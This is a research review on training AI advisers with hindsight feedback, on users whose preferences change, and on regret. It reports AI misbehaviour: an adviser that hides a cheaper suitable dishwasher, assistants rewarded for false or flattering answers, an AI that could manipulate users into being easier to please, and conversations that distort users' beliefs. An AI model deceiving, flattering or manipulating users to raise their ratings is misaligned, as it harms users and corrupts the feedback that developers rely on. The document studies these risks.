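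According to desire-based theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. If only the pianist's current desires count, he stops losing anything once he no longer wants to play, and the fox does make itself better off by deciding the grapes are sour. Some desire theorists avoid this by counting only what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. On this view, the pianist is still worse off if he stopped wanting to play only because he rationalised.

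Counting his past desires would also preserve the loss, but it gives odd results in other cases. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be in a band but now cares only about physics. It would be strange if her old desire gave her a strong reason to turn down a place to study physics. A further problem arises when people's desires depend on the life they lead, as in the marriage example. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that a theory risks incoherence if preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for her.

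Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list might include friendship, knowledge and the exercise of a talent. If so, the pianist's loss of music is still as great as it was on the first day, even though his recovery is good for him in other ways. But objective-list theorists have to defend what they put on the list. Anyone who includes hearing, for example, has to answer deaf people who say that their lives contain valuable things that hearing people never experience.

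These theories differ about the pianist mainly if his adaptation is complete. If he would have been happier playing and would still take the operation given the chance, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that he is worse off, even though he reports no regret.

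## Training AI on hindsight feedback, and models of users who change

People can be sincerely glad they made a wrong choice, so training an assistant on users' later reports risks rewarding bad advice. Most current ratings are also flawed, because users give them before they know how the advice turned out.

### Ratings and raised hopes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. They usually assume that

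P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(R(a) − R(b)))

Here R is how good an answer is for the person, β is how reliably people pick the better answer, and σ turns any number into a probability. If β is 1 and answer a is 2 points better, people prefer it 88% of the time.

Training AI on people's ratings works well when they can check an answer on the spot. But the value of advice depends on what happens later, which people have to guess, and the advice itself affects their guess. Suppose one chatbot correctly tells a customer that none of the televisions on offer has 8K resolution, and another wrongly tells her that one does. She is likely to leave the second conversation happier. If customers rate the chatbots right after the conversation, training will favour the false answer, even though nobody intended it to.

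*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people's preferences between unfinished pieces of work already reflect what they expect to follow. It proposes continuing the work to a result that can be checked and then reassessing the earlier steps. "Regret" here is a technical term for how far a choice falls short of a better alternative, not a feeling.

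### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing people the consequences of advice before asking them to rate it. They define a user's utility after a conversation that ends at time k as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to k + N

Here s is the state of the world, a is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is the reward she gets at each step. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and the conversation has left her in state of mind z. The two values are then

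Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over the states s that the user believes possible

Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over the states s that a world model predicts

Foresight value and hindsight value are both averages of how well things would go for the user across the possible states. Foresight value weights each state by how likely the user thinks it is, while hindsight value uses the probabilities from a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen.

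Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to a customer and one without it is worth −1. After talking to the chatbot, she is 90% sure that the set she is buying has 8K, but the world model's estimate is 10%. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot could raise the foresight value by praising the television more, but this would not raise the hindsight value as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot could still raise the hindsight value as an adviser should, by getting her to buy a better television.

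Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings get closer to the user's full utility as she sees more of the consequences. The consequences she hasn't seen can change the comparison between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.4 after 30. But the proof assumes that people add up their rewards correctly and that their preferences, θ, never change. The cold-water experiment showed that even a rating given after all the consequences could be wrong.

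### Training on simulated outcomes

The researchers simulated the customers because collecting real hindsight ratings would have meant letting people make bad purchases. They trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers, and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the customers and predict the outcomes.

The advisers worked in three settings: a shop, restaurant recommendations and a choice of online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight other features, such as a television's resolution. The adviser could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. She had one essential requirement and sometimes also wanted a low price. After talking to two advisers and deciding what to buy, she chose the adviser whose service she preferred. In ordinary training, she chose without learning the outcome of her purchase. With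 "partial hindsight" she first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether her purchase met the requirement, and with "oracle hindsight" she first received full information.

The researchers measured how well she had really done as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

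If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
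| Partial hindsight, outcomes from the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Simulated customers advised by an AI with ordinary training were almost completely satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. When the AI was trained on hindsight feedback instead, customers were less satisfied but better off, even when a weaker model predicted the outcomes. The pattern was similar for restaurant and course advice.

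However, partial hindsight can teach an adviser to hide alternatives. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but an adviser trained this way told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and partial hindsight would have confirmed that it met her requirement. People can't regret missing a better alternative they don't know about, so an assistant trained to minimise regret could succeed by keeping users ignorant.

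### A test with 200 people

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Participants had to look for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature and the price, and received answers the models had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

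| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not have told which model gave better advice. Judging by the averages and spread of the utility scores, roughly half of the people advised by the ordinary model bought something without the required feature, compared with about a tenth or fewer of those advised by the other model.

 

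This is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know its result, but weak evidence about experienced regret. Participants learned the result within minutes, and the typical person finished the study in just under five, so they had no time to get used to a disappointing television or come to like it. The researchers also chose the requirement, so participants had little reason to decide that they had never really needed 8K. Returning the product shows cognitive regret, but not necessarily pain. Because non-buyers learned nothing new, anyone wrongly talked out of a suitable product had no chance to regret not buying it.

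Researchers would have to follow real purchases for months to find out whether hindsight ratings remain useful after people have adapted. They would also need an independent measure of how good each purchase was, like the one in this study, to tell whether a rating had risen because the product proved useful or because its owner had come to accept it.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Hindsight training also depends on how realistic the simulated people are. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with 30 real people in each of ten scenarios, and it preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true match rate as low as about 70%, and comparing the simulation only with the majority leaves out the people who disagreed.

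Simulations may be less reliable when people aren't sure they want to buy anything. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a language model read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model scored the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

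The simulated messages scored 0.09 points too high on average for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 too high for those who never did. The customers who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but in 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that the customer might be bored or impatient greatly reduced the average error, but mostly by making eventual buyers seem too reluctant.

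An assistant trained on such simulations could therefore learn to overestimate how well pressure works. The study covers one company and doesn't measure regret, but the same error would matter for life advice. If simulated users rarely lose interest in a plan, an assistant will get too little practice with people who would be better off dropping it.

### Feedback from real life

Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for assistants to offer an optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users who opted in would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only after showing that they measured something worthwhile.

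They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but after several weeks it may have kept the user from facing the truth. Ratings of single answers would never reveal this. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that might:

- **Signs within each answer**, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty. These are cheap to score, but researchers would have to show that they predict later outcomes.
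- **A model that predicts how a conversation will end** from its first part. This gives the assistant feedback sooner, but the feedback is only as good as the prediction.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations**, preferring those that end with less regret or greater clarity. This is the most expensive, because developers have to wait for the outcomes.

They acknowledge that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and a threat to privacy, and that even an optional mode can be paternalistic. They reply that developers already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives but get less scrutiny.

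These are still mostly proposals. Researchers have measured delayed outcomes, for example in a trial with 2,302 people (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*), but no published study seems to have trained an assistant on the regret that real users reported weeks later. The timing of the measurement matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI designed to seek a relationship with users put them in a better mood than one designed to avoid it, but the benefit shrank with repeated use and long-term well-being did not improve.

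A delayed measure also has to measure the right thing. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) presents a method for learning from quick and slow feedback together, so that immediate reactions don't outweigh long-term results. One of its slow measures is how often users return to a platform, but people may return because the advice was good or because they have become dependent on it. The paper warns that the method could be used against users' interests.

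### Can AI predict how a user will feel?

If an AI could predict a user's later regret, it could take that regret into account without waiting a year. The closest attempt so far concerns much smaller decisions. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people for a week and asked them about their regret after social media sessions, 1,445 in all. It tested whether information available before a session, such as the time of day and the last app used, could predict above-average regret.

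When the researchers trained and tested the model on the same person's data from different times, its AUC was 0.732, or 0.740 with smartwatch data. An AUC of 0.74 means that the model would rank a random high-regret session above a random low-regret one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But by the researchers' standard, the model was reliable enough for practical use for only 5 of the 19 people with suitable watch data.

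Regret depended more on how far people had overshot their intended time than on how long they had spent. Here, people's later regret agrees with their earlier plan, which makes the regret a fairly safe guide. However, people reported the overshoot after the session, and those who felt bad about it may have exaggerated its size. The study also measured regret straight away, so it can't show whether the same method would work for a career.

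*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a related test, in which language models estimated people's life satisfaction from survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. Accuracy varied between countries. The models estimated satisfaction at the time of the survey, not how people would feel after a decision.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly. When the models rated each sum separately, nearly all rated gains more strongly than equal losses. One gave large wins the highest possible score but rated large losses only about half as strongly. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the gap between gains and losses mostly disappeared, and their ratings became nearly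 proportional to the amount of money.

The researchers asked the models to answer as if they were gambling themselves, so the results don't show how well a model would predict a particular user's feelings. They suggest that an assistant's estimate of regret could depend on whether a developer asks about the options one at a time or together. A model that underrates losses would tend to underestimate the regret of a user whose choice goes badly.

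An AI can also make a prediction persuasive without making it accurate. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 192 young adults about a major decision they were facing, such as whether to go to graduate school. Most then talked to one or more AI versions of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their voice. Each version played a future self who had taken one of the options, and the researchers had designed it to describe how that choice could turn out well.

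Of the people who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% changed their preference, compared with 10.8% of those who only thought about the decision. Meeting only one future self seemed to push people towards that self's option, though these results fell just short of statistical significance. When the system added a third option, 20% of people chose it. The study did not measure whether participants were later glad of their choices.

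This resembles the "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning that Harman criticised, except that here the gladness is fictional. A future self that is always content doesn't help the user tell which choice is better, because it would be just as content with the other choice. A more useful version would also let her meet a future self who took the option and regretted it.

### When the assistant can change the user

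The model in *RLHS* keeps the user's preferences fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let them change. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an AI's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for the user's whole state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and assume that the AI's actions can change it too:

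T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a turns world state s and state of mind θ into s′ and θ′. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same person can score the same event differently before and after she changes. A developer therefore has to decide whose scores count. Three of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

- **The initial self:** add up the rewards for everything that happens, using the values the user had at the start.
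- **The later self:** add up the same rewards, using the values she has at the end.
- **What both accept:** act only if every self the user could become, including her present one, would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. If several courses of action pass, rule out any that another one beats for some selves without being worse for the rest.

Suppose the woman with the job offer has three possible futures. She could stay where she is. She could move to the other city, which doesn't appeal to her much now but which she would come to like. Or the assistant could spend months persuading her to give up her career and most of her friends for a life spent largely talking to it, which she would find dismal now but would come to love.

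| Option | Score from her present self | Score from the self she would become |
|---|---|---|
| Staying put | 6 | 6 |
| The move she grows into | 4 | 8 |
| The change she is persuaded into | 1 | 9 |

Staying put scores highest by her initial self's ratings, with 6 points, and the persuasion scores highest by her later self's, with 9. Requiring both selves to accept the result also leads to staying put, because her initial self rates both alternatives below 6. None of these rules leads to the move, although it may well be the best option.

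A weighted average of the two selves' scores, like Pettigrew's, ranks moving first only for some weights. If w is the weight given to the later self, staying scores 6, moving scores 4 + 4w and persuasion scores 1 + 8w. Moving scores highest when w is between one-half and three-quarters. Above three-quarters, persuasion scores highest.

Carroll and colleagues also examine a rule that scores each year by the values she holds that year, and the result is similar. Suppose she spends the first year with her present values and every later year with her new ones. Over three years, staying scores 18, moving scores 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, and persuasion scores 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, so the assistant favours the move. Over five years, the totals are 30, 36 and 37, so planning further ahead is enough to make the assistant favour persuasion, which changes her into someone easier to please.

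Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the user can change only once. They prove that if the changed user would give higher average rewards in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing her. Planning less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because some harmful influence raises rewards immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts people right away but loses their trust later.

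### Why scoring by the later self rewards persuasion

An assistant can get a higher score from a user's later self by improving her life or by changing how she judges it, and the score doesn't show which happened. Finding her a better job is hard and depends on employers, while persuading her to be content with a worse one may take only conversation. If persuasion is easier, training will tend to favour it, even if nobody asked the assistant to manipulate people.

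Research on regret suggests several ways this could happen. An assistant could supply excuses for a bad decision, steer users towards final sales, send an encouraging message just before the follow-up survey, or avoid mentioning better alternatives, as the dishwasher adviser did. Each could lower reported regret without improving the decision. No study has shown an assistant learning all of them, but rewarding low regret creates an incentive to learn them.

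A developer can't distinguish manipulation from help by the scores alone, so banning options that the present self scores very low wouldn't solve the problem. The scores of 1 and 9 could equally describe an alcoholic who dreads treatment and will later be grateful for it, and most people would think that persuading him was justified. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where a different story with identical numbers can make the AI's influence seem desirable. A developer also needs to know how the change came about, which is why philosophers such as Howard ask whether people can defend their new values with reasons of their own.

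### Problems with protecting the initial self

Judging the AI by the initial self's values would remove the reward for winning over the later self, but it can trap people in values they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. If he now approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot may encourage it, even though he would have come to question it on his own.

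This rule can also lead an AI to change people in ways they will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial values would urge him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he was. The rule that every self must accept the result would prevent this, because Derek the poet would object.

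But that rule often leaves the assistant unable to do anything. The more selves a user could become, the more likely one of them will object to any given piece of advice. Even a self that could exist only after manipulation gets a veto. The rule also needs a clear definition of what counts as the AI doing nothing. If a user asks whether to accept a job offer that expires on Friday, an assistant that declines to answer may still affect what she does.

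Another rule uses the values the user would have developed without the AI. If the woman would have moved anyway and come to love her new city, her 8 for the move could count under this rule, but not the 9 that only persuasion would produce. But nobody can observe how she would have changed without the assistant, and the assistant gets no credit for helping her become wiser than she would have been alone. Carroll and colleagues find flaws in all eight rules, even when they assume the AI knows exactly what every possible self would want.

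### Later facts and earlier values

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to scoring by the later self, while Liang and colleagues describe RLHF ratings as foresight. Both can be right, because people give these ratings after the assistant has had a chance to influence them but before they know the consequences. The assistant can therefore get higher ratings by changing people's expectations as well as their values.

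Hindsight training mainly deals with the user's expectations. In the formula for hindsight value, the world model's predictions replace her beliefs about the facts, but her preferences still determine how good each outcome is. If a chatbot convinced a customer that she had never needed 8K, she might rate a television without it highly even after learning everything about the set. The experiments in *RLHS* left little room for this, because the researchers set the requirement in advance and judged each purchase against it using the facts revealed later.

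That combination works well for a television, since the customer wants the same thing before and after the purchase. It would also stop an assistant from gaining anything by persuading the woman to give up her career. But it would count against the move she would have come to value, because she rates it at only 4 by her earlier values. In a follow-up survey a year later, she would know far more about the new city, but she would judge it by the values she had acquired there. The developer would receive a single score reflecting both her new knowledge and her new values.

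## What deployed assistants aim for and what their users later report

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their assistants to do more than please users in the moment. This aim rules out some bad ways of earning a high rating, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve the user's present self or the future self who will live with the result of its advice.

### What developers say they want

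Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, partly on a description of the character it wants Claude to have. In that description, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". They accept reliance on Claude "that a person would endorse on reflection" and want people to leave their conversations feeling better off.

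These standards can conflict. People may leave feeling better off because an assistant flattered them, and nobody can observe their long-term flourishing yet. "On reflection" describes how carefully a user should judge, but not when. The woman whom an assistant persuades to give up her career and spend most of her time talking to it might reject that reliance after careful thought beforehand, and endorse it after equally careful thought afterwards.

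Askell and colleagues deal with such cases mainly by limiting how Claude may influence people. They describe flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, so Claude shouldn't use them even on someone who would later be glad of the result. Like Howard, they care how a change comes about as well as whether the person approves of it. They also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, so Claude can voice concerns about the job in the other city, but the woman who is asking now makes the choice.

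OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its aims in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". As described there, the commitment doesn't specify who decides what is beneficial, or when. A user might value her long evening conversations with ChatGPT at the time but think a year later that she should have spent those evenings with friends.

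OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's release note, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists five values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency and care can call for different responses. Respecting the woman's agency means helping her carry out the decision she makes now, while caring about her might mean warning her about how she could feel in a year.

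The March post also mentions guidance that protects the later self without predicting what she will want. When a model acts on a user's behalf, OpenAI wants it to limit irreversible actions and favour reversible ones, while still finishing the task quickly and well. An assistant that books a flight might therefore choose a refundable ticket. (The October revision changed the guidance on side effects, which included this advice.)

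Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as they intend. One reason may be that training rewards something else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central to training, and that most of it captures short-term preferences.

### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, because any of these can lead people to do things they later regret. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that her colleagues are plotting against her, tell her whether her partner is a good person, or write a break-up message that doesn't say what she means.

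To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the chats. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest for each kind of risk on a four-level scale from none to severe, and AI models then summarised groups of similar conversations. When the researchers compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" and "moderate" count as a match.

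Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Since software makes up about 40% of Claude's use, an average over all conversations understates the risk for someone asking whether to leave a partner.

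The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't prove that users wanted distorted advice, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more balanced answer. But if they had noticed the problem and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower than average.

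Whether such approval makes assistants worse depends on what developers do with it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF. They wrote 360 prompts that would tempt Claude into risky answers, had it answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer to each. This didn't reduce the share of risky answers or raise it much. Training with this preference model might therefore not worsen the problem much, but it wouldn't fix it.

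### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

In 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 270), users showed signs that their actions had actually been distorted, and in 0.048% (about 720) they showed signs of distorted beliefs. The two groups reacted very differently.

Those in the first group had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached, often to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, especially after the recipient rejected or blocked them. The researchers' summaries give illustrative phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some users blamed Claude, with phrases like "you made me do stupid things". Blaming the assistant evidently doesn't always remove regret, although it might reduce it.

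Users in the second group had come to believe, for example, that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still voiced their beliefs and expressed no regret.

This difference makes sense, because people can regret a choice only if they think another would have been better. An angry reply can make someone realize this within minutes of sending a message, but a false belief can keep them from realizing it indefinitely. Someone who wrongly thinks that her family is spying on her may believe she escaped danger by breaking off contact, and be grateful to the assistant for warning her. She will report less regret the more completely the assistant has misled her.

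Users' ratings followed the same pattern. Conversations with signs of distorted beliefs got more thumbs up than average, and those with signs of distorted actions got far fewer. But the second result is partly due to the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of distorted action. They would have missed anyone who sent an equally unsuitable message and didn't regret it.

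The method can also be wrong in the opposite direction. A user might send a message that says exactly what she feels, get a cold reply and wish she had kept quiet. Her regret would then be due more to bad luck than to the advice she received.

### Regret after the conversation ends

Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could find regret only if a user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. They point out that many people who regret following advice never do this, so their figures are likely too low.

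The shortfall probably varies by the kind of decision. Suppose 1,000 users send a message on an assistant's advice, another 1,000 leave their jobs on its advice, and 300 in each group eventually regret it. Of the 300 who regret their message, 150 do so while still using the conversation, and a third of these, or 50 people, tell the assistant. Of the 300 who regret leaving their jobs, only three are still using the same conversation when the regret sets in, and one mentions it. A developer who counted these remarks would conclude that career advice causes a fiftieth as much regret as advice about messages, although both cause the same amount.

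Errors by the AI doing the rating could also make the figures too high. If it wrongly found a distorted action in one of every 10,000 conversations, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.018%, so that figure isn't a reliable minimum. The true rate of later regret is still probably higher, because people usually don't discover that a career move was bad until after the conversation has ended.

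A user's silence also doesn't show that the advice helped. The user may still believe something false, may have come to terms with a bad result, or may have stopped using the assistant. Even a user who is content might have been just as content with the opposite choice.

### Following up after two to three weeks

Luettgau and colleagues avoided some of these problems by contacting everyone again and including a comparison group. Their 2,302 participants, a representative sample of people in the UK, each talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, a then widely used OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

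By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed its advice. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more depended on the advice. They followed more than 60% of the advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

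Following the advice didn't clearly make people better off. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed hobbies on a well-being scale that combined several questionnaires. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95% range from 0.07 points lower to 0.04 points higher. Any lasting benefit over discussing hobbies was therefore probably smaller than the initial 0.09-point shortfall.

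Compared with people who had not followed the personal advice, those who had were more likely to say that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. People in the hobby comparison group who had followed the chatbot's suggestions showed the same advantage. A company that surveyed only users who had asked for personal advice would miss this and would naturally take the difference as evidence that its advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

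The trial is a limited test of advice, partly because it measured well-being and not regret. Someone who has just left a bad relationship may be no happier after three weeks and still have chosen well. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The researchers blocked harmful answers before participants could see them, but these were only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

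A company could run a similar follow-up on a real product by randomly giving users one of two versions of its assistant and asking both groups the same questions weeks later. It would probably get fewer replies than the researchers, who recruited from an online research panel. It would also need to ask about facts, such as whether users still have the job they took, because people can come to accept good and bad outcomes alike.

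### How ratings change with repeated use

In other studies, people rated an assistant after each of many conversations. These ratings can show whether a good first impression lasts, but they aren't hindsight feedback, because each one concerns a conversation that had just ended.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated versions that sought a relationship with them as more engaging than versions that avoided one, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. The paper concludes that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

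As the weeks went on, people enjoyed the AI less but became more attached to it. They grew sadder about ending their conversations, and this sadness increased faster with the versions that sought a relationship.

Early ratings can also be too low. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships every day for five days. Some versions of the AI used earlier conversations or a questionnaire to tailor their answers to the user. After the first session, people were less inclined to act on advice from these versions than on advice from one that had no information about them. The difference shrank with later sessions, though it clearly disappeared only for the version that used the questionnaire. People also found every version more useful as the week went on.

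In the British advice trial, by contrast, giving GPT-4o personal information made people slightly more likely to say weeks later that they had followed its advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%). An initial reluctance to take personalised advice may therefore be a poor predictor of what people later do. The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

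Akbulut and colleagues also asked directly about regret, which few studies of AI advice have done. At the end of the fifth day, people who had used a personalised version did not express more regret, to a statistically significant degree, than the others about what they had shared or decided during the study. This is reassuring about the first few days with such an assistant, but it doesn't tell us much about relationship advice, where the consequences of a decision may take months to appear.

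### Flattering assistants

An assistant can get consistently good ratings and still have a downside that its users don't notice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic AI that agreed with and supported their views. Others talked to a neutral AI that offered several perspectives, or to one that challenged them, and another group used no AI in the study.

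After each session, people who used the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than people who used the neutral AI, found the conversation more helpful and were more determined to act on the advice. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, but the sycophantic AI made its users feel almost as understood as their friends and family did. The researchers think this comparison made human company seem less satisfying.

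The 0.19-point difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so other studies need to confirm it. If it is real, a survey about regret would probably miss it, because someone who finds her friends slightly less rewarding than before has no obvious reason to connect this with her chatbot. The researchers could detect it only because they had randomly assigned other people to a neutral AI.

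In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of AI without telling them which was which. After trying all three, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They usually said they felt understood and found the conversation easy, whereas people who preferred the challenging AI more often mentioned its objective advice.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans to reduce overly flattering language, according to the release notes on Releasebot. It left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged. If users react as they did in these experiments, the update could lower the ratings they give straight after a conversation, even if it is better for them over the following months.
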